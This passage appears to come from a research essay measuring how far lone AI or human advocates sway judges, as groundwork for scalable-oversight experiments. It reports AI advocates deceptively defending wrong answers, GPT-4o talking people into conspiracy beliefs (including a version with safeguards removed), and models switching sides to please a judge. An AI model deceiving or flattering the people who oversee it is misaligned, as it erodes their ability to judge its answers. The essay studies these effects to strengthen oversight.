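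Instead, students predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff after reading the plaintiff's arguments and 9.5 after reading the defendant's. The difference of 2.8 votes out of 20 is a gap of 14 percentage points, and it went in the same direction in all six cases. Students who read only the background predicted 10.3 votes. Brenner and colleagues then filmed actors delivering longer arguments for two of the cases, nearly four minutes per side. The predictions were 12.6 and 7.7, a gap of about 25 points.

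Hearing only one side also made the students more confident. When asked for a range they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes, those who had read one side gave slightly narrower ranges than those who had read both (10.4 votes wide, compared with 11.1). The predictions of students who had heard one side were generally less accurate, although those who read only the defendant's arguments in the written experiment did as well as those who read everything.

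In another experiment, with Stanford students, half the participants had to rate the expected strength of the missing side's arguments before making a prediction. This reduced the difference between the two sides from 7.1 votes to 2.7, or from about 36 points to 14. On average, they rated the missing side as only slightly weaker than the one they had read. The difference seems to have arisen mainly because people didn't think about the other side unless asked, rather than because they thought poorly of it.

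These students were predicting other people's votes, not giving their own verdicts. This helps in testing rationality, because the correct prediction was the same number whichever side a student read. But it makes the results a weaker guide to the size of a persuadability gap, since someone can be persuaded by an argument and still suspect that others won't be. The written arguments were also only a paragraph or two long, and nobody could question the lawyers.

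There appears to be no direct replication, but a larger recent experiment examined a related question. In *The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024), 1,261 Americans read an article about a school whose water supply was running out and recommended whether to merge it with another school. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and only one set of arguments, with no warning that anything was missing.

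People who read only the arguments for merging were 33 percentage points more likely than the control group to recommend it, and people who read only the opposing arguments were 32 points less likely, which makes a verdict gap of 65 points. People who read only one side considered their information as adequate as the control group considered the full article, and they were more confident in their recommendations (71 versus 65 on a scale of 0 to 100).

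This gap is far larger than the ones Brenner and colleagues found, but the missing warning may not explain the whole difference. Participants in the school experiment also learned new facts from the arguments and gave their own recommendations rather than predicting other people's. Their opinions were easier to correct than Gehlbach and colleagues expected. Most people kept their first recommendation after reading the missing arguments, but enough changed their minds that support for merging ended up close to the control group's.

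### Separating the causes of a large gap

If an experiment with our officials produced a gap of 50 points, at least five things could have contributed: trust in the AI, a question on which opinion was already evenly balanced, facts the officials hadn't known, a very skilled advocate, and officials who don't weigh arguments carefully. An experimenter can check for each of them.

Trust is the easiest to isolate. The experimenter tells half the officials that the advocate's side was chosen by coin toss and tells the other half nothing about how it was chosen. The difference between the two halves' gaps measures how much of the gap came from trust. The Brenner experiments suggest that some gap will remain among the officials who are told, since their participants knew that the side they read had been chosen at random.

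A second check is to show officials only the AI's answer (the side label), without its reasons. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, did something similar with AI judges on a very different task, deciding whether records in two databases describe the same thing. One pair consisted of a record for the film *The Fast and the Furious* and a record for the whole film series. The judges saw a system's decision, "match" or "non-match", and scored from 0 to 10 how well the evidence justified it. Reversing only the displayed decision changed the score by more than 2 points for between 53% and 99% of pairs, depending on the set-up. More capable judges were more sensitive to the reversal.

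Ravideshik and Kejriwal warn that this sensitivity isn't necessarily a bias. A judge scoring whether a decision is correct should change the score when the decision changes. The same ambiguity would arise if officials rated the AI's recommendation. Asking them to choose between signing and refusing avoids it, because the correct choice doesn't change with the label.

Combining the two checks requires eight groups of officials, because each of the two sides appears with and without arguments, and with and without disclosure of the coin toss. Suppose that without disclosure, the gap is 50 points with arguments and 20 with only the label, and that with disclosure, it is 30 points with arguments and zero with only the label. Trust would then account for about 20 of the 50 points, and the arguments for the other 30.

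### Balanced questions and missing facts

The 30 points due to the arguments could still be large mainly because opinion was evenly divided. If the officials' leanings follow a bell curve and each advocate shifts everyone by half a standard deviation towards its side, the gap is 38 points when the officials start out evenly split. It is only 14 points when 93% of them would sign without hearing an advocate. The officials are equally easy to influence in both cases, but on the balanced question more of them are close enough to the middle for the shift to change their verdict.

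Brenner and colleagues found the same pattern. One-sided arguments had the most effect in cases where the jury was almost evenly divided and readers found both sides persuasive. The effect tended to be smaller when the two sides' persuasiveness ratings were further apart (correlation −0.75). Six cases are only weak evidence, but the bell curve gives a good reason to expect this pattern.

To check for balance, the experimenter needs to know how opinion divides among officials who have read a neutral briefing and heard no advocate. The experimenter can then more easily compare gaps between questions with a similar split. This matters especially for moral and policy questions, because researchers tend to choose ones people disagree about. A large gap on contested moral dilemmas and a small gap on trivia could reflect this choice of questions rather than any special weakness in moral judgment.

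The neutral briefing can also be used to check whether the advocates were mainly supplying facts. For this check, officials in both arms read a briefing that includes every fact either advocate plans to use before the advocate speaks. If the gap falls from 30 points to 10, the officials were mostly responding to facts that the other advocate would have left out. The remaining 10 points come from emphasis, framing and the force of the arguments. Omission is a serious problem in experiments with answer keys too. Zhang and colleagues point out that many errors in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

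Learning new facts doesn't fully excuse a gap. An official who knows that the advocate selects its facts should expect there to be facts on the other side, even if she can't guess what they are. She might reasonably be surprised on one question, but a positive credence gap across a hundred questions means she is consistently failing to allow for what the advocate left out.

Neutral briefings are difficult to write on the questions where they would be most useful. A briefing on the agreement with China that starts with the danger of an arms race may leave a different impression from one that starts with the difficulty of inspections. One precaution is to commission two briefings from authors who disagree about the agreement and give each to a separate group. If 60% of officials would sign after reading one and 45% after reading the other, the briefings are themselves swaying the officials,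 and a 10-point gap measured after either one would be hard to interpret.

### Careless judges and outmatched judges

Once trust, balance and missing facts are ruled out as explanations, a large gap could mean that the officials aren't weighing the arguments or that the advocate's arguments are too good for them. To tell which, the experimenter can replace the best reasons in each speech with poor ones while keeping its length, tone and confidence the same. For example, the advocate for signing might drop the point that large training runs use too much electricity to hide and claim instead that treaties usually work out well.

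If the officials move just as far when they hear the weakened speeches, they are responding to something other than the reasons, such as fluency. If they move much less, they can at least tell a strong argument from a weak one. It is hard to weaken both speeches equally, so it helps to have other readers rate the speeches for quality without knowing which version they are reading.

An official who passes this test is not careless, but she may still be outmatched. That matters for oversight, where the aim is to supervise AI systems that argue better than the people judging them. In the extended version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues describe earlier work in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. An advocate's skill can explain a large gap without making the judge safer to rely on. Prompting people to think about the missing side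 could help a careless judge, as it did in the Stanford experiment, but an outmatched judge needs help from someone who can match the advocate, which is the argument for debate.

### When the AI chooses its own side

The experiment assigns the advocate's side by coin toss, but ordinary AI systems usually give the answer they consider best, and current models are right about most factual questions people ask them. A judge with a large gap may do quite well with such systems. For example, a judge might be right 90% of the time when the advocate defends the right answer and 30% of the time when it defends the wrong one, a gap of 60 points. She would be right 60% of the time with randomly assigned sides, but 83% of the time with an AI that picks the right answer 88% of the time.

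The 88% comes from *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison of the two arrangements by researchers at Google DeepMind. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the advocate and the same model or weaker ones as judges, on nine sets of questions with answer keys. All of these models are now long out of date. In what they call open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it would give if asked directly. The researchers had already run the advocate on both sides of every question, so instead of running new sessions, they kept the ones in which the assigned side matched that answer.

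The model's own answer was right for 88% of the questions that came with a source text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those involving images. The judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong, so they were very accurate when it was right and very inaccurate when it was wrong. Kenton and colleagues conclude that training an AI on such judgments would risk amplifying its mistakes. They also concede that ordinary consultancy is probably a weak baseline for debate, because its consultant defends the wrong answer half the time.

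One comparison by Kenton and colleagues suggests that an experiment with assigned sides can underestimate how easily an AI misleads the judge. Judges were less accurate when the wrong answer was the consultant's own than when the experimenters had assigned it. The researchers suspect this is because the questions the consultant gets wrong are harder than average. A coin toss also assigns wrong answers on easy questions, where the judge can often spot the mistake. Outside the laboratory, an AI will tend to be wrong on questions the judge also finds hard. The average gap may therefore be smaller than the gap on the questions the AI gets wrong.

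Filtering old sessions can change which answers the consultant defends, but it can't change what the judge believes about the consultant. Recchia and colleagues studied those beliefs directly. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the AI, GPT-4, was usually right, and it was right on 75% of the questions. They gave a probability for each answer, then saw GPT-4's answer, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of research suggestions written by the AI.

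After doing their research, participants were right 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% with them. They would have done about as well by accepting every answer the AI gave. The research helped somewhat, because their confidence in the AI's answer rose more when the answer was right than when it was wrong, but it rose in both cases. Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as support for its answer, although finding nothing in a 20-minute search on an unfamiliar subject is weak evidence.

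A preliminary experiment, in which 192 people answered four questions each, had a similar result. People who could chat freely with GPT-3.5 about difficult questions were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. Those who also saw the model's arguments for each answer scored 73%, statistically indistinguishable from the model's score.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model did better than either did alone. On the factual questions, participants who talked to the model for longer were more often wrong, and those who didn't talk to it did best. This is what we would expect if participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

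That strategy can produce impressive scores without any oversight. Suppose an official knows the answer to 40% of the questions and would have to guess the rest. Alone, she is right 70% of the time. If the AI is right 75% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the questions, she can reach 85% by deferring to it whenever she doesn't know, which is more than either would score alone. If a coin toss instead decides which side the AI argues, her gap is 60 points and her accuracy falls back to 70%, the highest possible with a gap of that size. She never checked the AI's work on the questions where she needed help, but this shows up only when the AI's side is assigned.

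The strongest argument for assigning sides is that it helps predict the effects of training. Training an AI on judges' approval rewards it for choosing whichever answer is easier to defend, even if it would otherwise have given a different one. In the earlier worked example, the advocate won 72% of its cases when it argued for signing and 59% when it argued for refusing. An AI rewarded for winning would therefore argue for signing every time, whatever the merits of the agreement. The experimenter can predict this choice because the experiment measured both success rates. If the AI had always given its honest opinion, the experiment would have measured the judge's response to only one side of each question, which isn't enough to make the prediction.

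Free choice imitates everyday use better, and it is the right test of whether people defer too much to a system with a good record. But a good record means less on questions without an answer key, where nobody can check how often the AI was right. Recchia and colleagues worry that even highly trained judges will assume that a very capable model is competent in every area. An official who has seen an AI correctly answer hundreds of questions about law and engineering may trust its opinion on the agreement with China, although those answers are no evidence about how it weighs national advantage against shared risk.

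## How far do lone advocates move judges on questions with known answers?

When a question has an answer key, the gap equals the judges' accuracy with an honest advocate minus their accuracy with a dishonest one. Researchers have published both figures, or enough to reconstruct them, for several experiments, so we can see how large real gaps are and whether judges with larger gaps are also less accurate. None of the four studies below calculates a persuadability gap, so all the gaps and margins of error given for them are new calculations from their published figures.

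### Judges who did better when the AI was lying

The oldest of these experiments produced a negative gap. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them undergraduates on its debate team, to act as both experts and judges on questions about science-fiction stories. The lone advocate was GPT-4 in 76 sessions and a human expert in 96. Judges were right 74% of the time when GPT-4 defended the correct answer and 87% of the time when it defended the wrong one, a gap of −13 points.

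Human advocates had the opposite effect. Judges were right in 60% of the sessions where the advocate defended the wrong answer, and in 74% of all 96 sessions. If half the advocates were honest, judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the advocate was honest, a gap of about 28 points. The coin tosses may not have produced an exactly even split. If between 40% and 60% of the advocates were dishonest, the gap was between 23 and 35 points.

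With so few sessions, the 95% interval for GPT-4's gap runs from about −31 to 5 points, so the true gap could be zero. The difference between the two kinds of advocate is clearer, at about 41 points (interval 17 to 65). Both intervals are somewhat too narrow, because the same few people judged many sessions and some questions came from the same story.

About 27 of the 41 points come from the sessions with dishonest advocates. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied badly, perhaps because it was trained to be helpful and honest. A judge who caught it in a clumsy lie, or coaxed it into making a good case for the other answer, had a strong sign that it was defending the wrong answer. When GPT-4 was honest, there was no lie to catch, but the judge couldn't be sure of that and stayed doubtful.

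The other 14 points come from the honest sessions, where GPT-4 also argued for the truth less effectively than humans did. Advocates could quote up to 500 characters of the story per round. Humans used 402 on average and GPT-4 used 169. Repeatedly quoting the same passage gives the judge little reason to believe an honest advocate, and about a quarter of what GPT-4 quoted was material it had already shown, compared with 2% for humans.

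So the negative gap reflects a weak advocate, not unusually resistant judges. People from the same small pool were fooled in two out of five sessions when a skilled human was lying to them. This is hard to see from overall accuracy, which was 80% with GPT-4 and 74% with human advocates, a difference that could be due to chance.

The judges were also overconfident. They were right about three quarters of the time, but their average score was −1.16 with GPT-4 and −1.24 with human advocates, below the −1 they would have scored by declaring 50/50 at the start and stopping there. The small penalty for extra rounds explains part of the gap.

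### What happens when advocates get more persuasive

If GPT-4's gap was negative because it argued badly, making an AI argue better should raise the gap. Khan and colleagues tested this on questions from the same collection of stories. They had a model write several versions of each argument, up to 32 in some set-ups. A second model, which couldn't see the story, estimated how likely each version was to persuade a judge, and the consultant used the one it rated highest. This method needs no answer key, since it selects arguments only by how persuasive they are expected to be.

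As the number of versions of each argument to select from grew, consultants won more often, and dishonest consultants improved more than honest ones. The accuracy of the AI judge, GPT-4 Turbo, fell. Khan and colleagues think this happened because training on human feedback had already made the models good at defending correct answers but poor at defending wrong ones, which left more room for selection to improve the dishonest arguments.

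A higher average win rate means a larger gap, but accuracy didn't have to fall. Suppose an advocate's success rate rises from 80% to 85% when it defends the truth and from 50% to 65% when it defends a falsehood. The gap rises from 30 to 50 points, and accuracy falls from 65% to 60%. If the 15-point gain had been on the truthful side and the 5-point gain on the false side, the gap would still have risen to 50 points, but accuracy would have risen to 70%. Khan and colleagues found that, at least in these models, greater persuasive skill helped advocates more when they defended wrong answers than when they defended right ones.

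AI judges' accuracy fell to 54% when consultants chose the best of 16 versions of their arguments, not far above the 48% the judges scored with only the question and the two answers.

In conversations of up to six rounds, honest and dishonest consultants both became less persuasive to AI judges as the rounds went on, so the gap shrank and accuracy rose. Khan and colleagues suggest that the judge became less inclined to go along with the consultant as a second model asked the consultant more questions.

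Human judges did better, with 78% accuracy, compared with 60% for people who saw no arguments. Their gap can be estimated from their mistakes, which occurred in 22% of consultancies. In 74% of those mistakes, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and in 13% an honest consultant had chosen its quotations poorly. Dishonest consultants therefore account for 74% to 87% of the mistakes. If honest and dishonest consultants were equally common, judges were wrong in 33% to 38% of sessions with a dishonest consultant and 6% to 11% of sessions with an honest one, a gap of 21 to 33 points.

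Khan and colleagues came close to using the gap as a measure of persuasiveness. In a smaller trial, they used Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 as consultants, both weaker than GPT-4 Turbo. Human judges' accuracy differed less between honest and dishonest consultants than it had with GPT-4 Turbo, which Khan and colleagues took as a sign that the weaker models were less persuasive.

The 21 human judges had fairly similar accuracy with honest consultants, but their accuracy with dishonest ones varied widely. The average gap of 21 to 33 points probably includes some judges who were seldom misled and others who were misled most of the time.

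### A quiz with paid persuaders

The reading experiments used small groups of trained judges. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited a much larger and less specialised group of 1,242 people online, and randomly assigned 888 to be quiz takers and 354 to be persuaders. Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers, drawn from trivia, illusions and forecasts. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they were promoting.

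Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader before answering, and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to promote the right or wrong answer on each question, so each quiz taker with a persuader saw both. They gave quiz takers only a mild warning, that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful", and didn't mention that the partner would push the wrong answer half the time.

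People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time. Those paired with Claude were right 82.4% of the time when it argued for the correct answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one, a gap of 27 points. For those paired with human persuaders, the figures were 78.0% and 62.4%, a gap of 16 points.

Liu and colleagues also report compliance, the share of answers that matched the one the persuader argued for. Compliance with Claude was 89% when it was truthful and 46% when it was deceptive, compared with 85% and 35% for the human persuaders. These rates imply that judges were more accurate with a truthful persuader than with a deceptive one by 34 points for Claude and 20 for the humans. With only two answers available, following a truthful persuader is the same as being right, so compliance and accuracy should agree, and it isn't clear why they don't. The forecasting questions can't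 be the whole reason, because the human persuaders' figures also disagree on trivia and illusions alone. The discrepancy leaves some doubt about the size of each gap, but less about the difference between them, because Claude's gap was 12 to 14 points larger by either measure. Doubling the difference in overall compliance gives a similar figure, 15 points, with a 95% interval from 9 to 21.

Compared with the solo group, who answered alone, people were 7.8 points more accurate with truthful human persuaders and 7.8 points less accurate with deceptive ones. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when truthful and lowered it by 15.1 when deceptive. Quiz takers already knew most of the answers, so there was more room to lower accuracy than to raise it. Claude's truthful arguments removed about 41% of the errors that people made alone, while its deceptive arguments spoiled about 22% of the answers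 they would have got right. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about the high starting accuracy and recommend questions on which people begin closer to 50%.

A follow-up used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. People answering alone were right 75.3% of the time. With DeepSeek, they were right 83.6% of the time when the model was truthful and 57.8% when it was deceptive, a gap of 26 points. The follow-up had no human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with those from the original experiment on the trivia and illusion questions. By the compliance measure, the gap on those questions was 27 points for DeepSeek and 18 for the human persuaders. This comparison is weaker than the one between Claude and the human persuaders because the two groups of participants came from separate experiments.

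The human persuaders weren't professionals. They had a financial incentive but wrote an average of only 14 words per question, compared with 70 for Claude and 51 for DeepSeek. Unlike Khan and colleagues, Liu and colleagues didn't equalise argument length, though length explained less statistically than one might expect. The most consistent predictor was how often a persuader used words of total certainty such as "completely", which accounted for only about 1.5 points of Claude's advantage of roughly 8 points in compliance. Counting these words also can't show whether the certainty itself persuaded people or accompanied something else in Claude's style that did.

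### How the quiz takers learned to resist

Claude's influence weakened during the quiz. Its success rate fell by about 1.6 points per question when it was deceptive and by about 0.5 points when it was truthful, though the smaller decline could be chance. Together, these declines shrank the gap by about 2 points per question. If the decline was steady, Claude's gap by the compliance measure fell from about 43 points on the first question to 25 on the last, not far above the human persuaders' average of 20. Accuracy rose by about 5 points over the quiz because most of the lost influence was deceptive. DeepSeek's influence declined in much the same way, while the human persuaders' influence hardly changed.

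One reason may be that people noticed when the models argued for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues examined cases in which a quiz taker stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer after the persuader had argued for the wrong one. After such a case, compliance with Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%, while compliance with human persuaders barely changed, from 60.0% to 59.1%. If the drop only reflected well-informed quiz takers who would have resisted anyway, it should have appeared with human persuaders too.

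This kind of learning depends on the judge knowing some of the answers. A quiz taker who is sure of one answer can recognise a bad argument against it and become more careful on the next question. Our official deciding about the agreement with China can't test the AI this way unless she first questions it on subjects she knows well.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The quiz takers had little personal stake in the answers. In the next experiments, participants chose the topic themselves. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and the analysis included only those who started between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to talk with a version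 of GPT-4o that argued for the theory or one that argued against it, for up to ten messages. Afterwards, participants rated their belief again.

Costello and colleagues use conspiracy theories as a stand-in for claims that are very probably false, but acknowledge that some have turned out to be true, so the answer key is less certain than a quiz's. Because they measure degree of belief, the result is a credence gap in scale points, which can't be converted into a share of verdicts.

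In the first of three experiments, 1,092 participants talked with a version of GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.7 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, a gap of about 26 points (95% interval 23 to 28). One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99.

In the second experiment, 814 people talked to GPT-4o with OpenAI's safeguards in place. The model argued for conspiracy theories as readily as in the first experiment. Belief rose by 11.9 points when it argued for a theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against one, a gap of about 25 points.

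These averages are nearly symmetric, but the sizes of individual shifts differed between the two directions. In the first experiment, arguments against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguments for it moved only 8% that far. Arguments in favour more often produced small shifts. The gap also varied by subject, from about 19 scale points for claims about rigged American elections to 45 for the claim that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job. Only 56 people discussed the election claims and 43 the 11 September claim, so the exact figures are unreliable.

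People's impressions of the AI did not protect them from being misled. They rated its arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than its arguments against them, and said they learned more new information from them. They also found the AI less adversarial when it argued in favour, perhaps because it was agreeing with something they half believed. Their trust in AI increased more after it argued for a conspiracy theory than after it argued against one.

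Costello and colleagues then told the misled participants about the deception and used another AI to rebut the false claims. Belief fell to about 6 points below its starting level in the first experiment and 3 below in the second. The correction reversed the damage, at least immediately afterwards, although it combined new arguments with news of the deception.

### Telling the advocate to stick to the truth

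In their third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it defended. Belief rose by 4.8 points when it argued for a theory and fell by 11.2 when it argued against one, a gap of 16 scale points (interval 13 to 19). Nearly all the reduction came from the false side.

Part of this reduction arose because GPT-4o didn't really support the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. It often began by arguing for the theory but, as it brought in accurate facts, ended up arguing against it. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. The remaining 85% must therefore have raised belief by about 8 points, so the gap would have been about 19 scale points instead of 16 if GPT-4o had always supported the theory. Costello and colleagues describe the effect in these conversations as 67% smaller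 than in the second experiment, but their other figures suggest that it was about two thirds as large, or only a third smaller.

An advocate who says only true things can still have a considerable gap. Costello and colleagues used another AI model to rate the accuracy of nearly 96,000 statements from the conversations on a scale of 0 to 100. In the third experiment, the average was 90 when GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories and 91 when it argued against them. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations supporting a theory, belief rose by 13, 10 and 8 points in the first, second and third experiments. The model chose suggestive facts and left out the context that would have explained them.

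### Do larger gaps go with lower accuracy?

In the table, accuracy is the average of the honest and dishonest arms where both are available, and the overall figure otherwise. The quiz gaps are calculated from accuracy, with the compliance version in brackets. The conspiracy experiments have no accuracy score, so the last column gives the average change in belief across both arms. A fall is a move towards the presumed truth.

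| Study and advocate | Judges | Gap | Accuracy without an advocate | Accuracy with an advocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | University debaters and researchers | −13 points | about 50% | 80% |
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | University debaters and researchers | about 28 points | about 50% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | 21 trained annotators | 21 to 33 points | 60% | 78% |
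| Liu and colleagues, paid persuaders | Online quiz takers | 16 (20) points | 70% | 70% |
| Liu and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Online quiz takers | 27 (34) points | 70% | 69% |
| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek v3 | Online quiz takers | 26 points | 75% | 71% |
| Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o without safeguards | Online participants | 26 scale points | not scored | belief rose by 0.8 |
| Costello and colleagues, ordinary GPT-4o | Online participants | 25 scale points | not scored | belief fell by 0.5 |
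| Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o told to be truthful | Online participants | 16 scale points | not scored | belief fell by 3.2 |

Within each study, accuracy was lower where the gap was larger, but often only slightly. The pattern was clearest in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, where the AI judge's accuracy fell steadily as the consultants became more persuasive. In the quiz, Claude's gap was 12 points larger than the human persuaders', but accuracy was only about 1 point lower. The instruction to be truthful produced both the smallest gap and the largest net move away from conspiracy theories.

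The pattern does not hold across studies. Human experts in the reading experiment had a gap of about 28 points, and their judges were 74% accurate. Claude had a similar gap of 27 points, but its judges were 69% accurate. The paid persuaders had a much smaller gap than the human experts, and their judges were less accurate.

The gap is the sum of the honest and dishonest advocates' pulls, whereas average accuracy changes by half the difference between them. The paid persuaders pulled 7.8 points in each direction, so they had a gap of about 16 points and no effect on average accuracy. Pulling 20 points each way would also have left average accuracy unchanged. Very large gaps do force accuracy down, but none of these judges came close to the highest accuracy possible with their gap.

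The gap also doesn't measure whether listening to an advocate made judges more accurate. With gaps of 20 to 30 points, judges' accuracy rose about 18 to 24 points above their unaided accuracy in the reading experiments, but fell 1 to 5 points below it in the quiz. The most likely reason is that advocates in the reading experiments could show judges verbatim quotations from the story. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, AI judges became less accurate. In the quiz, the advocates had no such text to quote, and the judges already knew most of the answers.

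Other differences between the studies make it unwise to rank them by the size of their gaps. The judges in the reading experiments knew that the advocate might have to defend a wrong answer, and they had practice in spotting this. The quiz takers had only a vague warning. The people discussing conspiracy theories thought they were talking to an ordinary AI assistant, so their gap includes the effect of any trust they placed in it. Costello and colleagues also selected undecided people, who had room to move either way. All the AI advocates date from 2023 or 2024. If persuasive skill keeps raising the gap, as it did for Khan and colleagues, present models would probably produce larger gaps on the same tasks.

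## How far do lone advocates move judges on moral and policy questions?

AI judges vary widely in how far they follow a lone advocate on questions without an answer key. In an experiment on moral dilemmas, the gap was at most about 45 points. When an AI user argued politics and philosophy with ordinary chatbots, the median chatbot's gap was between 68 and 89 points. Two large experiments show that AI also changes people's views on policy, but neither seems to have run the AI on both sides of the same issue, so a gap can't be calculated from them. The gaps given here are new calculations from published figures.

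### Moral dilemmas before a fixed judge

The 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. They began with 250 moral scenarios and 50 contentious questions of opinion. In one scenario, a scientist realises that the military will probably use her creation for mass destruction and must decide whether to keep working on it. The advocates were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, all models from 2024 and 2025. The judge was always Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker Anthropic model.

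Before the sessions, Carro and colleagues measured what each advocate already believed. They asked each model every question five times, required a clear stance in no more than 50 words, and treated the most common answer as the model's belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model changed its answer, leaving 145. The models rarely contradicted themselves when asked the same question repeatedly, with average inconsistency scores between 0.01 and 0.02 on a scale from 0 to about 1.10. The researchers still describe their method as relatively weak, and there is no agreed way to measure a language model's beliefs.

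In a lone-advocate session, the advocate made three statements and answered the judge's questions between them, and the judge then chose one of the two answers. Each advocate first argued for the side it preferred to defend, then argued for the other side in a second session. With four advocates, each question received eight verdicts, apparently four after arguments for each answer.

This is the right design for calculating a gap, but Carro and colleagues show the advocates' wins and losses only in a chart, without the numbers. They do report that, on average, 77.7% of the eight verdicts on a question matched the judge's more common answer, which limits how large the gap can be.

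Suppose the judge chooses A in six of the eight sessions on a question and B in two. The gap is largest if the advocate argued for B in both sessions that ended in B. The judge then chose A in all four sessions with an advocate for A and in two of the four with an advocate for B, a gap of 50 points. In general, the gap can't exceed twice the share of verdicts for the less common choice. That share averaged 22.3%, so the average gap was at most about 45 points, and the advocates won at most about 72% of their cases.

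The true gap could be much smaller, and it would be zero if the minority verdicts were split evenly between the two sides. Some of those verdicts were probably noise, since a judge that flipped a coin for each of eight verdicts would still give its more common answer 64% of the time on average. The researchers have published their data, so it should be possible to replace this ceiling with an exact figure.

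### Were the questions really contested?

Carro and colleagues take the judge's consistency as a sign that its prior beliefs substantially influenced its decisions. That seems likely, but the choice of questions may also explain much of the consistency. They deliberately included scenarios with little ambiguity. In one, a courtroom judge must decide whether to take a large bribe to let a guilty defendant go. In another, a personal trainer considers claiming qualifications he doesn't have. An AI judge that condemns bribery whoever is arguing might still be persuaded on a question that divides people.

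Discarding questions on which any model wavered probably made this worse. It ensured that each advocate had a clear belief, as the experiment required, but also removed the questions on which a model like the judge would have been easiest to sway. The ceiling of 45 points on these 145 scenarios is therefore weak evidence of how far a judge would move on a question like the agreement with China.

The instructions may have weakened the advocates too. Before each session, the advocate read a description of the judge's personality, which the researchers had written to clash with the advocate's own belief. In one example, an advocate that ranked duty above retribution read that the judge was a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. The actual judge had no such personality and was told to be objective, so the advocates were trying to persuade a different kind of judge from the one they faced.

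Models given these descriptions often abandoned their own belief and picked the side that the described judge would like. They rarely did this without one. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they would be arguing alone, and the two OpenAI models switched more often when they expected an opponent. An AI that is free to choose its side may therefore tell an official who favours signing that she should sign. Her agreement wouldn't show whether the AI could also have persuaded her to refuse, which is another reason to assign sides on questions like this.

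### Advocates with opinions of their own

All four models won more often as lone advocates when they argued for what they already believed, and the effect was strongest for o3. Carro and colleagues found the same pattern in debates and take it as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

If a model argues better for its own beliefs, the two halves of the gap no longer measure the same thing. Suppose our officials would split evenly without hearing an AI, and the advocate privately favours signing. It argues well for signing, and 73% sign. It argues weakly for refusing, and 42% still sign. The gap is 31 points, made up of a 23-point pull towards signing and an 8-point pull towards refusing. The two pulls differ only because the advocate argued better for signing, but the result could be misread as showing that the officials are more open to the case for signing.

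With a second AI that favours refusing, 58% of officials might sign after the speech for signing and 27% after the speech for refusing. The gap is again 31 points, but the speech for refusing now has the larger effect. If officials heard each side from the AI that believed in it, 73% would sign after the speech for signing and 27% after the speech for refusing, a gap of 46 points. Using one advocate for both sides would then understate how far a committed advocate could move them. Using several advocates with different beliefs would fix this, but that may be impossible on questions where all the available models agree.

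However well the models argued, their win rates may also have been higher because the judge, a language model trained in a similar way, shares their beliefs. If a judge ignored every argument but agreed with the advocate's own view on 80% of questions, the advocate would win 80% of its cases when it argued for what it believed and 20% when it argued against it. Belief would appear to have a large effect on persuasion, even though the persuadability gap would be zero.

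Carro and colleagues can't rule this out, because they didn't record what the judge would have decided without any arguments. They recommend measuring judges' prior beliefs in future work. Their check on argument quality gives some reason to suspect shared beliefs. They asked GPT-5-chat to compare arguments that a single model had written for and against its belief on the same question. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

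The arguments that lost more often were the ones rated higher in quality. Carro and colleagues suggest that this may resemble human deception, which takes effort and often produces longer and more elaborate stories. But we would also expect this result if the judge started out on the other side and good arguments weren't enough to move it. The invented personalities also complicate the comparison, because a model arguing against its belief was writing for a listener it expected to agree. Either way, ratings of argument quality are a poor substitute for measuring what the judge decides.

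### The same questions in debate

Carro and colleagues also had every pair of models debate all 145 questions before the same judge, with three turns each of about 200 words. In the simultaneous version, both debaters wrote each round without seeing the other's argument, and the judge read every debate in both orders. In the sequential version, the second debater could read and answer the first debater's argument in the same round, and had the last word.

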